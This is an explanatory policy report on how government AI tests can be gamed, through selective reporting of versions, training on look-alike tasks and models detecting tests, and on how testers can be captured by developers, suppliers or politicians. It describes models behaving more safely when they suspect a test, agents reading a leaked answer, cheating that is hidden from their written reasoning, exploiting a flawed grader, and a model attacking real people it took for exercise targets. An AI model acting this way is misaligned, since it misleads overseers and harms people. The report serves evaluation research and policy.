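The bias is usually smaller in practice, because versions of one model answering the same questions tend to be lucky or unlucky together. If half the variance in each score came from shared luck, the best of 27 scores would be about 2.9 points too high. Versions also differ in quality. If their true accuracies had a standard deviation of 2 points and their errors were independent, the top-scoring version would score about 5.7 points above the average, and only about half of that gap would reflect better accuracy.

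Meta tested 27 private model versions on Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard, before releasing Llama 4 in 2025. Visitors ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Singh and colleagues studied about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models, and found that the site let a few companies test unreleased versions and publish only the one they preferred.

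To measure the advantage, the researchers entered one model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance could easily explain the gap. A company that could hide the lower score would have gained four places. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

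The simulations in the paper are less convincing because the gain from testing ten versions is given as about 100 points in one passage, while the gain from 20 versions is given as about 50 in another. Most of the researchers also worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but they disclosed this, and the experiment with identical copies doesn't depend on their judgement.

Government testers often test several versions of a product too, as they did with Anthropic's classifiers. This is a good way to find and fix faults, but the best score from the series would be poor evidence of how safe the final product is.

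### Training on look-alike tasks

Developers can also write thousands of tasks that resemble a test without copying any of its questions. For the heron item, a company might generate 10,000 Linux machines with badly protected files. Its model would become very good at finding such files, but perhaps no better at other kinds of attack.

Singh and colleagues trained a model with a fixed budget and varied how much of the training data came from Chatbot Arena. As the share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test drawn from the same kind of questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it gained little on other tasks.

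Some companies have much more of this material than others. Google and OpenAI each received roughly a fifth of the Arena's data. A company that runs its own model for the site receives every question visitors put to that model. A government that tests a closed model on the developer's own servers could likewise reveal its test to the developer with every run.

### Models that suspect a test

Leading models are fairly good at telling tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models records of 413 tests and 333 real conversations or coding sessions, and asked which were which. The researchers scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would score 0.5, and each closed-model developer's newest model beat its predecessors.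 Two of the researchers are at UK AISI, and the software works with any test written for Inspect.

Because Li and colleagues asked models directly, their figures are closer to an upper limit on what models would notice unprompted. Some of the skill is also shallow. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied 37 smaller open models, including Alibaba's Qwen models and models trained on DeepSeek's outputs. Twenty-four did better than chance, and the best, a Qwen model, scored 0.71. When the researchers separated a prompt's format from its purpose, the best score fell to 0.62 and two of the stronger models dropped to about chance, because they had mostly been recognising the look of an exam question.

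A model noticing a test matters only if it changes what the model does. The clearest evidence on Chinese models comes from *Evaluation Faking* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a Fudan University study that gave models 313 forbidden requests disguised as role play. In one condition the prompt did not mention a test, and in another it described the evaluation in detail, including how the testers would score the responses. The table shows how often the models responded safely.

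| Model | Developer | No mention of a test | Told about the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek (China) | 55% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek (China) | 1% | 34% |
| QwQ-32B | Alibaba (China) | 9% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Alibaba (China) | 72% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Alibaba (China) | 5% | 5% |
| Mistral Large | Mistral (France) | 3% | 78% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta (US) | 5% | 10% |

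A notice that detailed is close to an instruction to behave. Fan and colleagues also tried a subtler clue, letting the model see its five most recent exchanges. Qwen2.5-32B responded safely 6% of the time when those exchanges were ordinary and 44% when they came from the test. But a model can evidently recognise a test without acting on it. When DeepSeek-R1 saw exchanges from the test, its reasoning mentioned a test in 92% of cases, yet its rate of safe responses was only 7%, compared with 2% when the exchanges were ordinary.

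Newer Western models often consider whether they are being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, April 2026) reported that, when the models could reason first, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 17% of scenarios and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 36%. In December, according to ifeng's account of UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of episodes of a pre-release test. The scenarios differed, so the figures don't measure a trend, and a model that considers the possibility may still reject it.

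Anthropic's figures come closer to measuring an effect. Using tools that read a model's internal states, Anthropic judged that suspicion of a test had shaped a real choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives hardly any indication of how the model's behaviour changed, or by how much. The objection is fair, because a reader cannot tell whether to trust the safety results less or more.

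Awareness of being tested can make a model behave better or worse. Telling Claude Fable 5.2 that it was in a benchmark cut its cheating on one task from 34% to 7%, but the same statement barely affected Fable 5.1 (peralice, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*). When OpenAI compared safety tests with similar decisions in real use, however, all six models it studied did worse in the tests (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*). In the same study, simply telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's true aim or a false one moved the results substantially in opposite directions.

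A model may also do harm because it mistakes a real situation for a test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) examines an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during a UK AISI cyber test. In later simulations, the model often concluded on poor grounds that its targets were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would hurt real people. Testers therefore can't correct for test awareness by subtracting a few points from every safety score.

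### What the defences stop and what they cost

| Defence | What it mainly stops | Main cost | Where governments use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out questions | Training on leaked questions | Outsiders can't check the questions | US testbed and classified benchmark; Chinese officials' own questions; planned EU tests |
| Limited submissions | Picking the best version | Developers get less feedback | NIST's face recognition tests |
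| Rotation | Training on old questions | Scores are harder to compare over time | China's question banks |
| Fresh tasks | Memorised answers; some look-alike training | Few tasks, so wide margins of error | US testbed; some UK cyber tests |
| Checks against real use | Misleading results from test awareness or look-alike training | Access to private user data | UK AISI, on a small scale |
| Inspection of records | Cheating during the test | Staff time | UK and US; the EU receives samples |

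Held-out questions work best when the developer never receives them, which is why NIST's AITE programme uses an isolated environment. The answers also have to be kept out of the model's reach on the test machine. CAISI once found that agents had discovered a Cybench answer in a configuration file they could access.

Limiting submissions takes little effort, and NIST has long made face recognition developers wait months between submissions. Singh and colleagues proposed letting developers test at most three private versions at a time and barring them from hiding scores afterwards. In the worked example, going from 27 versions to three would cut the bias from 4.1 points to 1.7. Testing the winner again on 500 new questions would remove the bias, because the luck that helped it win the first round would not carry over.

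China's filing system does nearly the opposite, since companies can keep trying. Suppose a chatbot gives acceptable answers 88% of the time and needs at least 900 out of 1,000 to pass. It has about a 3% chance of passing one assessment, but about a 25% chance of passing at least one of ten independent ones. The main safeguard against a chatbot passing by luck is that officials also try it themselves.

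Rotating questions protects a test only if somebody other than the developer writes the new ones. China's standard calls for monthly updates, but each company maintains its own question bank. Rotation also makes it hard to tell a better model from an easier set of questions. Testers can keep some questions in every edition to link the scores, but the link is imprecise. With 100 shared questions and 70% accuracy, the standard error of the score on those questions is about 4.6 percentage points. The shared questions are also the most likely to leak.

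Fresh tasks protect a test more thoroughly, particularly if they change the kind of problem as well as the details. But each one takes expert work, so there are rarely many. OpenAI collected 20 newer flaws for ExploitBench, for example, and a score of 50% on 20 tasks has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. AITE avoids some of this work because outside laboratories bring unpublished data they already have.

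Road measurements exposed the gap between Volkswagen's test results and its real emissions, and checks against real use could expose a similar gap in AI. As a modest start, Souly and colleagues at UK AISI took records of the institute's staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and ran similar jobs in a simulation. The best model could tell the simulated jobs from the real ones only 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But even in a realistic simulation, models still recognised as tests the scenarios that gave them a chance to sabotage safety research, partly because few real users ask for such things.

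Developers have far better records of real use than any government. OpenAI has begun tracking the gap between its safety tests and real use, and a government could ask for those figures. The AI Office is in the strongest legal position to demand them, though users' privacy should limit what it sees.

UK AISI inspects records by hand for every capability result it publishes. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes an earlier exercise in which staff systematically reviewed 6,390 test records, and some records for a single model ran to dozens of pages. NIST warns that reading everything can take too long and that spot checks may miss rare cheating. If agents cheat successfully in 0.3% of runs, a random sample of 100 records has about a 26% chance of including a case. The five samples that developers send to the AI Office would have less than a 2% chance.

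AI tools can search all the records, so CAISI and UK AISI both use them, but the tools also miss cases. UK AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning. Closing the loophole beforehand is better where possible. After the incident with Mythos 5, UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute then restricted internet access and began monitoring tests as they run. The restrictions make cheating harder, but they also make the tests less realistic, because a real attacker would have internet access.

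### When training for the test is the aim

A state that builds a good test may want developers to train for it. The insurers who designed the small overlap crash test hoped manufacturers would study it and build stronger cars, and the manufacturers did. If Chinese officials want a chatbot that refuses to help with terrorism but still answers questions about history, a company that trains on thousands of both kinds of question is doing what the officials want.

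This is a good reply about look-alike training if the test samples the skill widely enough. It doesn't help with memorised answers or lucky versions, because in those cases the model hasn't improved. A government can find out which has happened by keeping a second test of the same skill in a different form. If a model gains 12 points on the official test and 9 on the second, most of the improvement is probably real. If it gains only 2 on the second, the developer has mostly taught it the official test. The insurers' passenger-side crash tests worked this way.

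The reply is weaker for tests of how a model chooses to behave. Breaking into a well-built test network takes some real hacking skill unless the model cheats, but a model that behaves well in 500 simulated temptations may have learned to recognise that they are simulated. When peralice tested Fable 5.2 on a set of traps designed to tempt models into cheating, the model hardly ever cheated in most of them, but it did exploit a flawed grader on an ordinary programming task. The work took a couple of days and peralice calls it tentative, but training on traps would produce this pattern.

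Governments therefore have good reason to publish practice material for the skills they want and to keep their behavioural scenarios out of training data. Tests of dangerous skills also need protection, because a developer hoping to stay below an EU or NSA threshold may prefer a low score, and a model can fail a hacking test even when it has the skill.

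## Capture: who ends up controlling the tests?

Officials decide what a government test contains, who may see the questions and what happens to the results. To run the test, they depend on developers for models, politicians for money and, often, outside suppliers for questions. Any of these groups can use what it provides to gain control of the test.

### How to tell capture from cooperation

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries usually get the regulation they want, because a rule worth a lot to a few companies may cost each member of the public very little, so the companies lobby hard and hardly anyone else notices. As an example, he showed that American states tended to set stricter weight limits for trucks where railways faced more competition from road transport. In AI, a large developer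 might welcome a compulsory test that a start-up could not afford.

In *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991), Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole modelled an agency that can hide what it learns about a company from the politicians who oversee it. The more money the company would lose if the information came out, the more it will offer the agency to hide it. If a test result would delay a launch and cost an AI developer £50 million, for example, the developer could gain by spending anything up to that amount to suppress the result. It would have little reason to influence the tester if the result were confidential and had no consequences. A government that attaches consequences to its tests therefore gives developers more reason to try to capture the testers.

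Capture can happen without a bribe or even a request. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner, in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010), described companies sending regulators more technical material than anyone else can process. The EU's AI Office is exposed to this because about 40 people there have to read long reports from the developers they supervise. James Kwak's *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014) argued that regulators tend to adopt the views of people they identify with, look up to or know socially. AI testers and developers often have the same training and friends, and may worry about the same risks.

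Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), thought that scholars diagnosed capture too readily. They wanted anyone alleging it to say what the public interest required, show that policy had moved away from it towards the industry's interests, and show that the industry had deliberately caused the shift. By that standard, neither weekly meetings between a tester and a developer nor a jointly repaired safeguard proves capture. It would be much better evidence if a tester repeatedly dropped questions after complaints from developers that had done badly on them. The same standard works for capture by suppliers or politicians, but it works less well for a shared outlook, because nobody need have intended it.

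### What developers can withhold

Britain needs developers' consent to test their unreleased models. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, says voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that companies will give early access, disclose incidents, or act when the government's assessment of a model's safety differs from their own.

A tester in this position may keep quiet without any pressure from the developer. Suppose UK AISI's private reports lead a company to fix four serious faults in each new model, and the company will release ten more models. If publishing an embarrassing result has a 10% chance of ending UK AISI's access, the expected loss is four fixes (0.1 × 10 × 4). A tester that cared only about the public would publish the result only if doing so would do more good than four fixes. If it stayed silent for this reason,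 outsiders could not distinguish its silence from capture.

There is little public evidence that developers have used this power to suppress results. OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra included UK AISI's unfavourable result, which a company determined to control its tester would probably have left out.

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) cites a Politico report that in September the White House asked the leading developers to withhold new models from UK AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access returned after 17 days. No British law required the developers to share their models, so a request was enough to interrupt access. As long as access is voluntary, anyone with enough influence over the developers can interrupt it, including a foreign government.

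Developers can also influence what officials find out. When Scale AI, a company that sells data and testing services, announced its partnership with the US AI Safety Institute, it said that developers could take the new tests and choose whether to share the results with the institute. Suppose ten developers take a test and four of their models have a serious fault. If all six developers with sound models share their results but only two of the other four do, officials see a fault in 25% of the models when the true rate is 40%.

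Some developers also help design the tests. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes work on shared frameworks, datasets and workflows for assessing AI risks, which builds on research by the company's red team. That team's experience is useful, but a company that helps choose the data can steer a test towards problems it already knows how to solve.

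Staff movement is harder to judge. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to the AI minister, and asked how the government would protect commercially valuable information. ARIA does not test models, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that UK AISI develop a research agenda with it, possibly on ways to verify AI agreements, which would bring the conflict closer to UK AISI's work.

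In the United States, the person chosen to lead the government's AI testing may have lost the post because he had worked for a developer. The Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead CAISI in April 2026. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reported that he lost the post once the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the official explanation was only that the department had decided to go in another direction. If the department had published a rule on past employment beforehand, outsiders could tell whether it was managing a conflict of interest or excluding people from a company the White House disliked.

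The best defence of these close relationships is that few people outside the leading developers have trained or attacked the most advanced models. UK AISI has recruited strong technical staff despite paying less than the private sector, and a ban on hiring former developer employees would probably rule out some of the best candidates. Access to developers' private tools also helped government testers find faults in 2025.

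This is a good reason to have developers help with testing, but not to let them decide what to publish. Developers also have less of the expertise than this argument implies. When the UK government set up its institute, it argued that only governments could run some national security tests, because these require very sensitive knowledge. The American nuclear agency's work on Anthropic's classifier supports that argument.

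### DualChem and the company that built it

Governments that lack the staff to write tests can buy them. On 28 October 2026, Scale released DualChem, the first benchmark from its research agreement with CAISSI, about 20 months after the two announced the partnership. DualChem measures how much language models help with chemistry that has both legitimate and harmful uses.

Older safety benchmarks mostly contain openly harmful requests, which a model can learn to recognise by their wording. DualChem has 600 realistic questions that either a student or a poisoner might ask. The questions cover molecular design, synthesis, purification, validation and the handling of information. Chemistry experts, most with advanced degrees, wrote them, and evaluators with PhD-level expertise reviewed each one (Sehwag, 2026, *Introducing DualChem*).

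Scale tested more than 30 leading models. On average they answered about 50% of the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67%. With 600 questions, the standard error is about 2 percentage points, so luck can't explain that difference. Scale also tested people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry on dual-use tasks. They scored about 32% without a model and about 48% with one.

That 16-point gain is large, but it is weak evidence of how much beginners would gain. Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, told FedScoop (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026) that the team wanted to learn how much a novice could gain. Someone with a chemistry degree already knows how to follow a procedure and can spot some bad advice. A true novice might gain less because they couldn't use the answers, or more because they knew almost nothing to begin with.

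The models often recognised that a question had a dangerous use but answered most of these questions anyway. Sehwag's team expected a model to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. The models' ratings of danger also agreed only weakly with the experts'. Answering an ambiguous question is not necessarily a fault, since most people who ask how to purify a compound have a good reason. It is more worrying that a model's judgement of the risk had so little connection with its decision to answer.

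So far, the division of work between Scale and the government looks like ordinary contracting. Max Fenkell, who runs Scale's government relations, told FedScoop that the company asked which area of national security to start with and the government picked chemistry. CAISI and other government experts also helped set the scope and the categories of questions. Fenkell said that officials must interpret the results and make the policy decisions.

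The government could later come to depend on its supplier. Fenkell said that Scale could easily build such tests "over and over again" in any field the government cares about, and so provide a testing capacity for the whole of government. If CAISI bought its chemistry, biology and cyber tests from one company, it would find that company hard to replace, and its own staff might lose the skill to notice a bad test. A supplier hoping for the next contract also has some reason to conclude that each new danger needs a new benchmark. Sehwag's announcement concludes that independent assessments can help policymakers and procurement teams, which may well be true, though Scale has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells such assessments.

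The more immediate problem is that Scale also sells to developers. In a 2024 press release, Scale said that its data powered the world's most advanced models and advertised its "deep partnership with every major model builder". Meta bought a 49% stake in Scale in June 2025 and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang. The government's chemistry test therefore comes from a company that supplies the developers whose models will be tested and is partly owned by one of them. China has a similar overlap, since RealAI helped draft the filing standard and also sells tests to companies.

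Nothing suggests that Scale has shown the questions to a customer, and doing so would badly damage its reputation. But Fenkell said the key was to hold the questions back so that no model had ever seen them, and Sehwag's announcement describes no barrier between the staff who write government tests and those who supply training data.

CAISSI could check for leaks by commissioning another 100 similar questions from a different laboratory. Suppose a model scores 67% on DualChem and 50% on the new questions. The standard error of the difference is about 5 points, so the drop would be too large to attribute to chance, though the new questions might be harder. But if most models dropped by 5 points and one developer's models dropped by 17, officials would have good reason to investigate.

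Scale defends outsourcing by arguing that an in-house testing system would be costly, slow to build and unlikely to meet demand. CAISI's budget makes this plausible. ABC News puts it at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and a staff of specialists in every dangerous field would be expensive. The EU also buys tests from outside groups. But a government that outsources test writing still needs a few people who could write the tests themselves, or it can't judge what it has bought.

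Several governments' tests are a weaker check on each other if they all come from one supplier. Scale AI (2025) announced an agreement with South Korea's AI Safety Institute a year before DualChem, and it hoped from the start to offer the American arrangement to other institutes.

Britain might also become dependent on suppliers by promoting them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want UK AISI to help British testing companies grow, partly by making Inspect the industry standard and helping to set the requirements for government contracts. They cite a government estimate that the industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. UK AISI would then be setting requirements for companies it was supposed to promote, and it might hesitate to set one that most of them would fail. Their proposal that the UK's national accreditation body certify the companies would remove some of this conflict.

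### When politicians choose the subject

The clearest American example of capture is the AI Action Plan's instruction to check Chinese models for "Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship", which NIST repeated in its March 2026 slides. In its first DeepSeek assessment, CAISI also ran the check on American models, which made the result more informative, but the list of narratives came only from the Chinese government's propaganda.

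China's filing test also examines political content, but it affects users very differently. It enforces censorship, whereas CAISI was looking for censorship, and CAISI's findings did not stop anyone from selling or using a model. In both countries, though, political leaders decided which political statements a technical agency should look for, and neither government asked its testers to look for its own inaccurate claims. CAISI could make its test fairer by testing for false official claims from several countries, including the United States, and having outside historians judge the answers.

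British ministers have also changed what their institute studies. When they renamed it in 2025, they gave it a team on criminal misuse, including the use of AI to make child sexual abuse images. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* quoted a joke in The Register that people could enjoy their biased, racist AI as long as they didn't use it for terrorism or sex crimes. A government can reasonably put child abuse ahead of bias, but a developer that follows its priorities will have less reason to work on bias.

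In the United States, political control now goes beyond choosing what to test. In May 2026 a spokesperson said the government had renegotiated CAISI's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directions and the Action Plan, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In November two former officials said the White House had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. Critics feared that the White House might soften or suppress findings to please the industry. By then OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The request fits Stigler's theory if OpenAI expects a friendly tester, but a company that wanted competent testing would ask for the same thing.

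Defenders of political control have a strong argument that elected governments should set testing priorities, because voters can remove a government that tests for the wrong things but not a laboratory director. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argues that decisions about which risks society should accept must rest with a government accountable to Parliament. Some people also told the Associated Press that a closer connection to President Trump could bring CAISSI more prominence and perhaps more money.

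That argument supports publicly choosing which subjects to test, but not influencing the scoring or which results are published, because voters can't object to an instruction they never hear about. The Action Plan's instruction on Chinese propaganda was at least public, so anyone could criticise it. An informal reporting line is much harder to check, as was the reported June order to pause CAISI's publications.

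The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) argues for letting CAISI publish partly because its research on DeepSeek helps businesses avoid unsafe Chinese platforms. But independence matters most when a result is unwelcome, and CAISI did publish one unwelcome finding, that DeepSeek V4 Pro was often cheaper than a comparable American model.

### Safeguards and who has adopted them

| Safeguard | Who has adopted it | Main weakness |
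|---|---|---|
| Funding separate from developers | UK AISI, CAISSI and the AI Office, which use public money | Politicians control the budget |
| Legal right of access | The EU; China, through filing | Strengthens the state's control as well as the tester's |
| Several evaluators | The UK and US, by agreement; the international network | They may share suppliers or face the same pressure |
| Open methods | The UK, for Inspect; CAISI, in its assessments; China, for the filing standard | The NSA's benchmark and Chinese officials' own questions stay secret |
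| Conflict rules | The EU, for outside experts who evaluate models; general civil service rules in the UK and US | Often don't cover suppliers or standards committees |

Public funding stops developers from paying their testers, but it leaves the testers dependent on the politicians who set the budget. A budget fixed for several years would give testers more freedom to publish unwelcome results. The EU's three-year contract for chemical, biological and nuclear tests provides some of this protection, though more to the contractor than to the AI Office.

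A legal right of access would do the most to reduce developers' power in Britain, though it would not protect a tester from its own government. The MPs' committee listed the lack of such a right among ten gaps in British AI safety rules. In August the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended the voluntary system but did not rule out legislation, as eWeek reported. Such a law might not have prevented the 17-day interruption, because American companies would still have had to choose between two governments, but it would have given them a legal reason to refuse the White House's request.

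Having several evaluators is useful only if they can disagree. The AI Safety Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* describes an agreement to test models jointly and share access to them. Suppose three testers of a model each have a 20% chance of suppressing a serious finding. If they act independently, the chance that all three suppress it is 0.8% (0.2³). If half of each tester's 20% comes from pressure that affects all three at once, such as a threat to withdraw access, that chance rises to about 10%. A fourth tester would help if it had its own legal right of access, but hardly at all if it depended on the same companies.

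Open methods let outsiders notice when a test has begun to favour somebody's interests. A government can keep the questions secret and still publish who wrote them, who paid, what the test covers and when any of this changed. For a secret benchmark such as the NSA's, independent assessors could do some of this checking, as the Federation of American Scientists proposed.

The EU has the clearest conflict-of-interest rule. Articles 68 and 92 of the AI Act together require the outside experts who evaluate models for the Commission to be independent of any AI provider. A company like Scale, which has developers as customers and is partly owned by one of them, would probably struggle to qualify. Shanghai AI Laboratory, which both builds and ranks models, would certainly struggle. The rule does not cover the standards committees where companies hold most of the seats.

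Applying this rule strictly everywhere would leave governments with very few suppliers, because most companies that are good at testing AI also work for developers. CAISI could still have Scale write questions if Scale disclosed its contracts with developers and kept the question writers separate from its training-data business. NIST could then hold the final questions, add some from another source and run the test itself.
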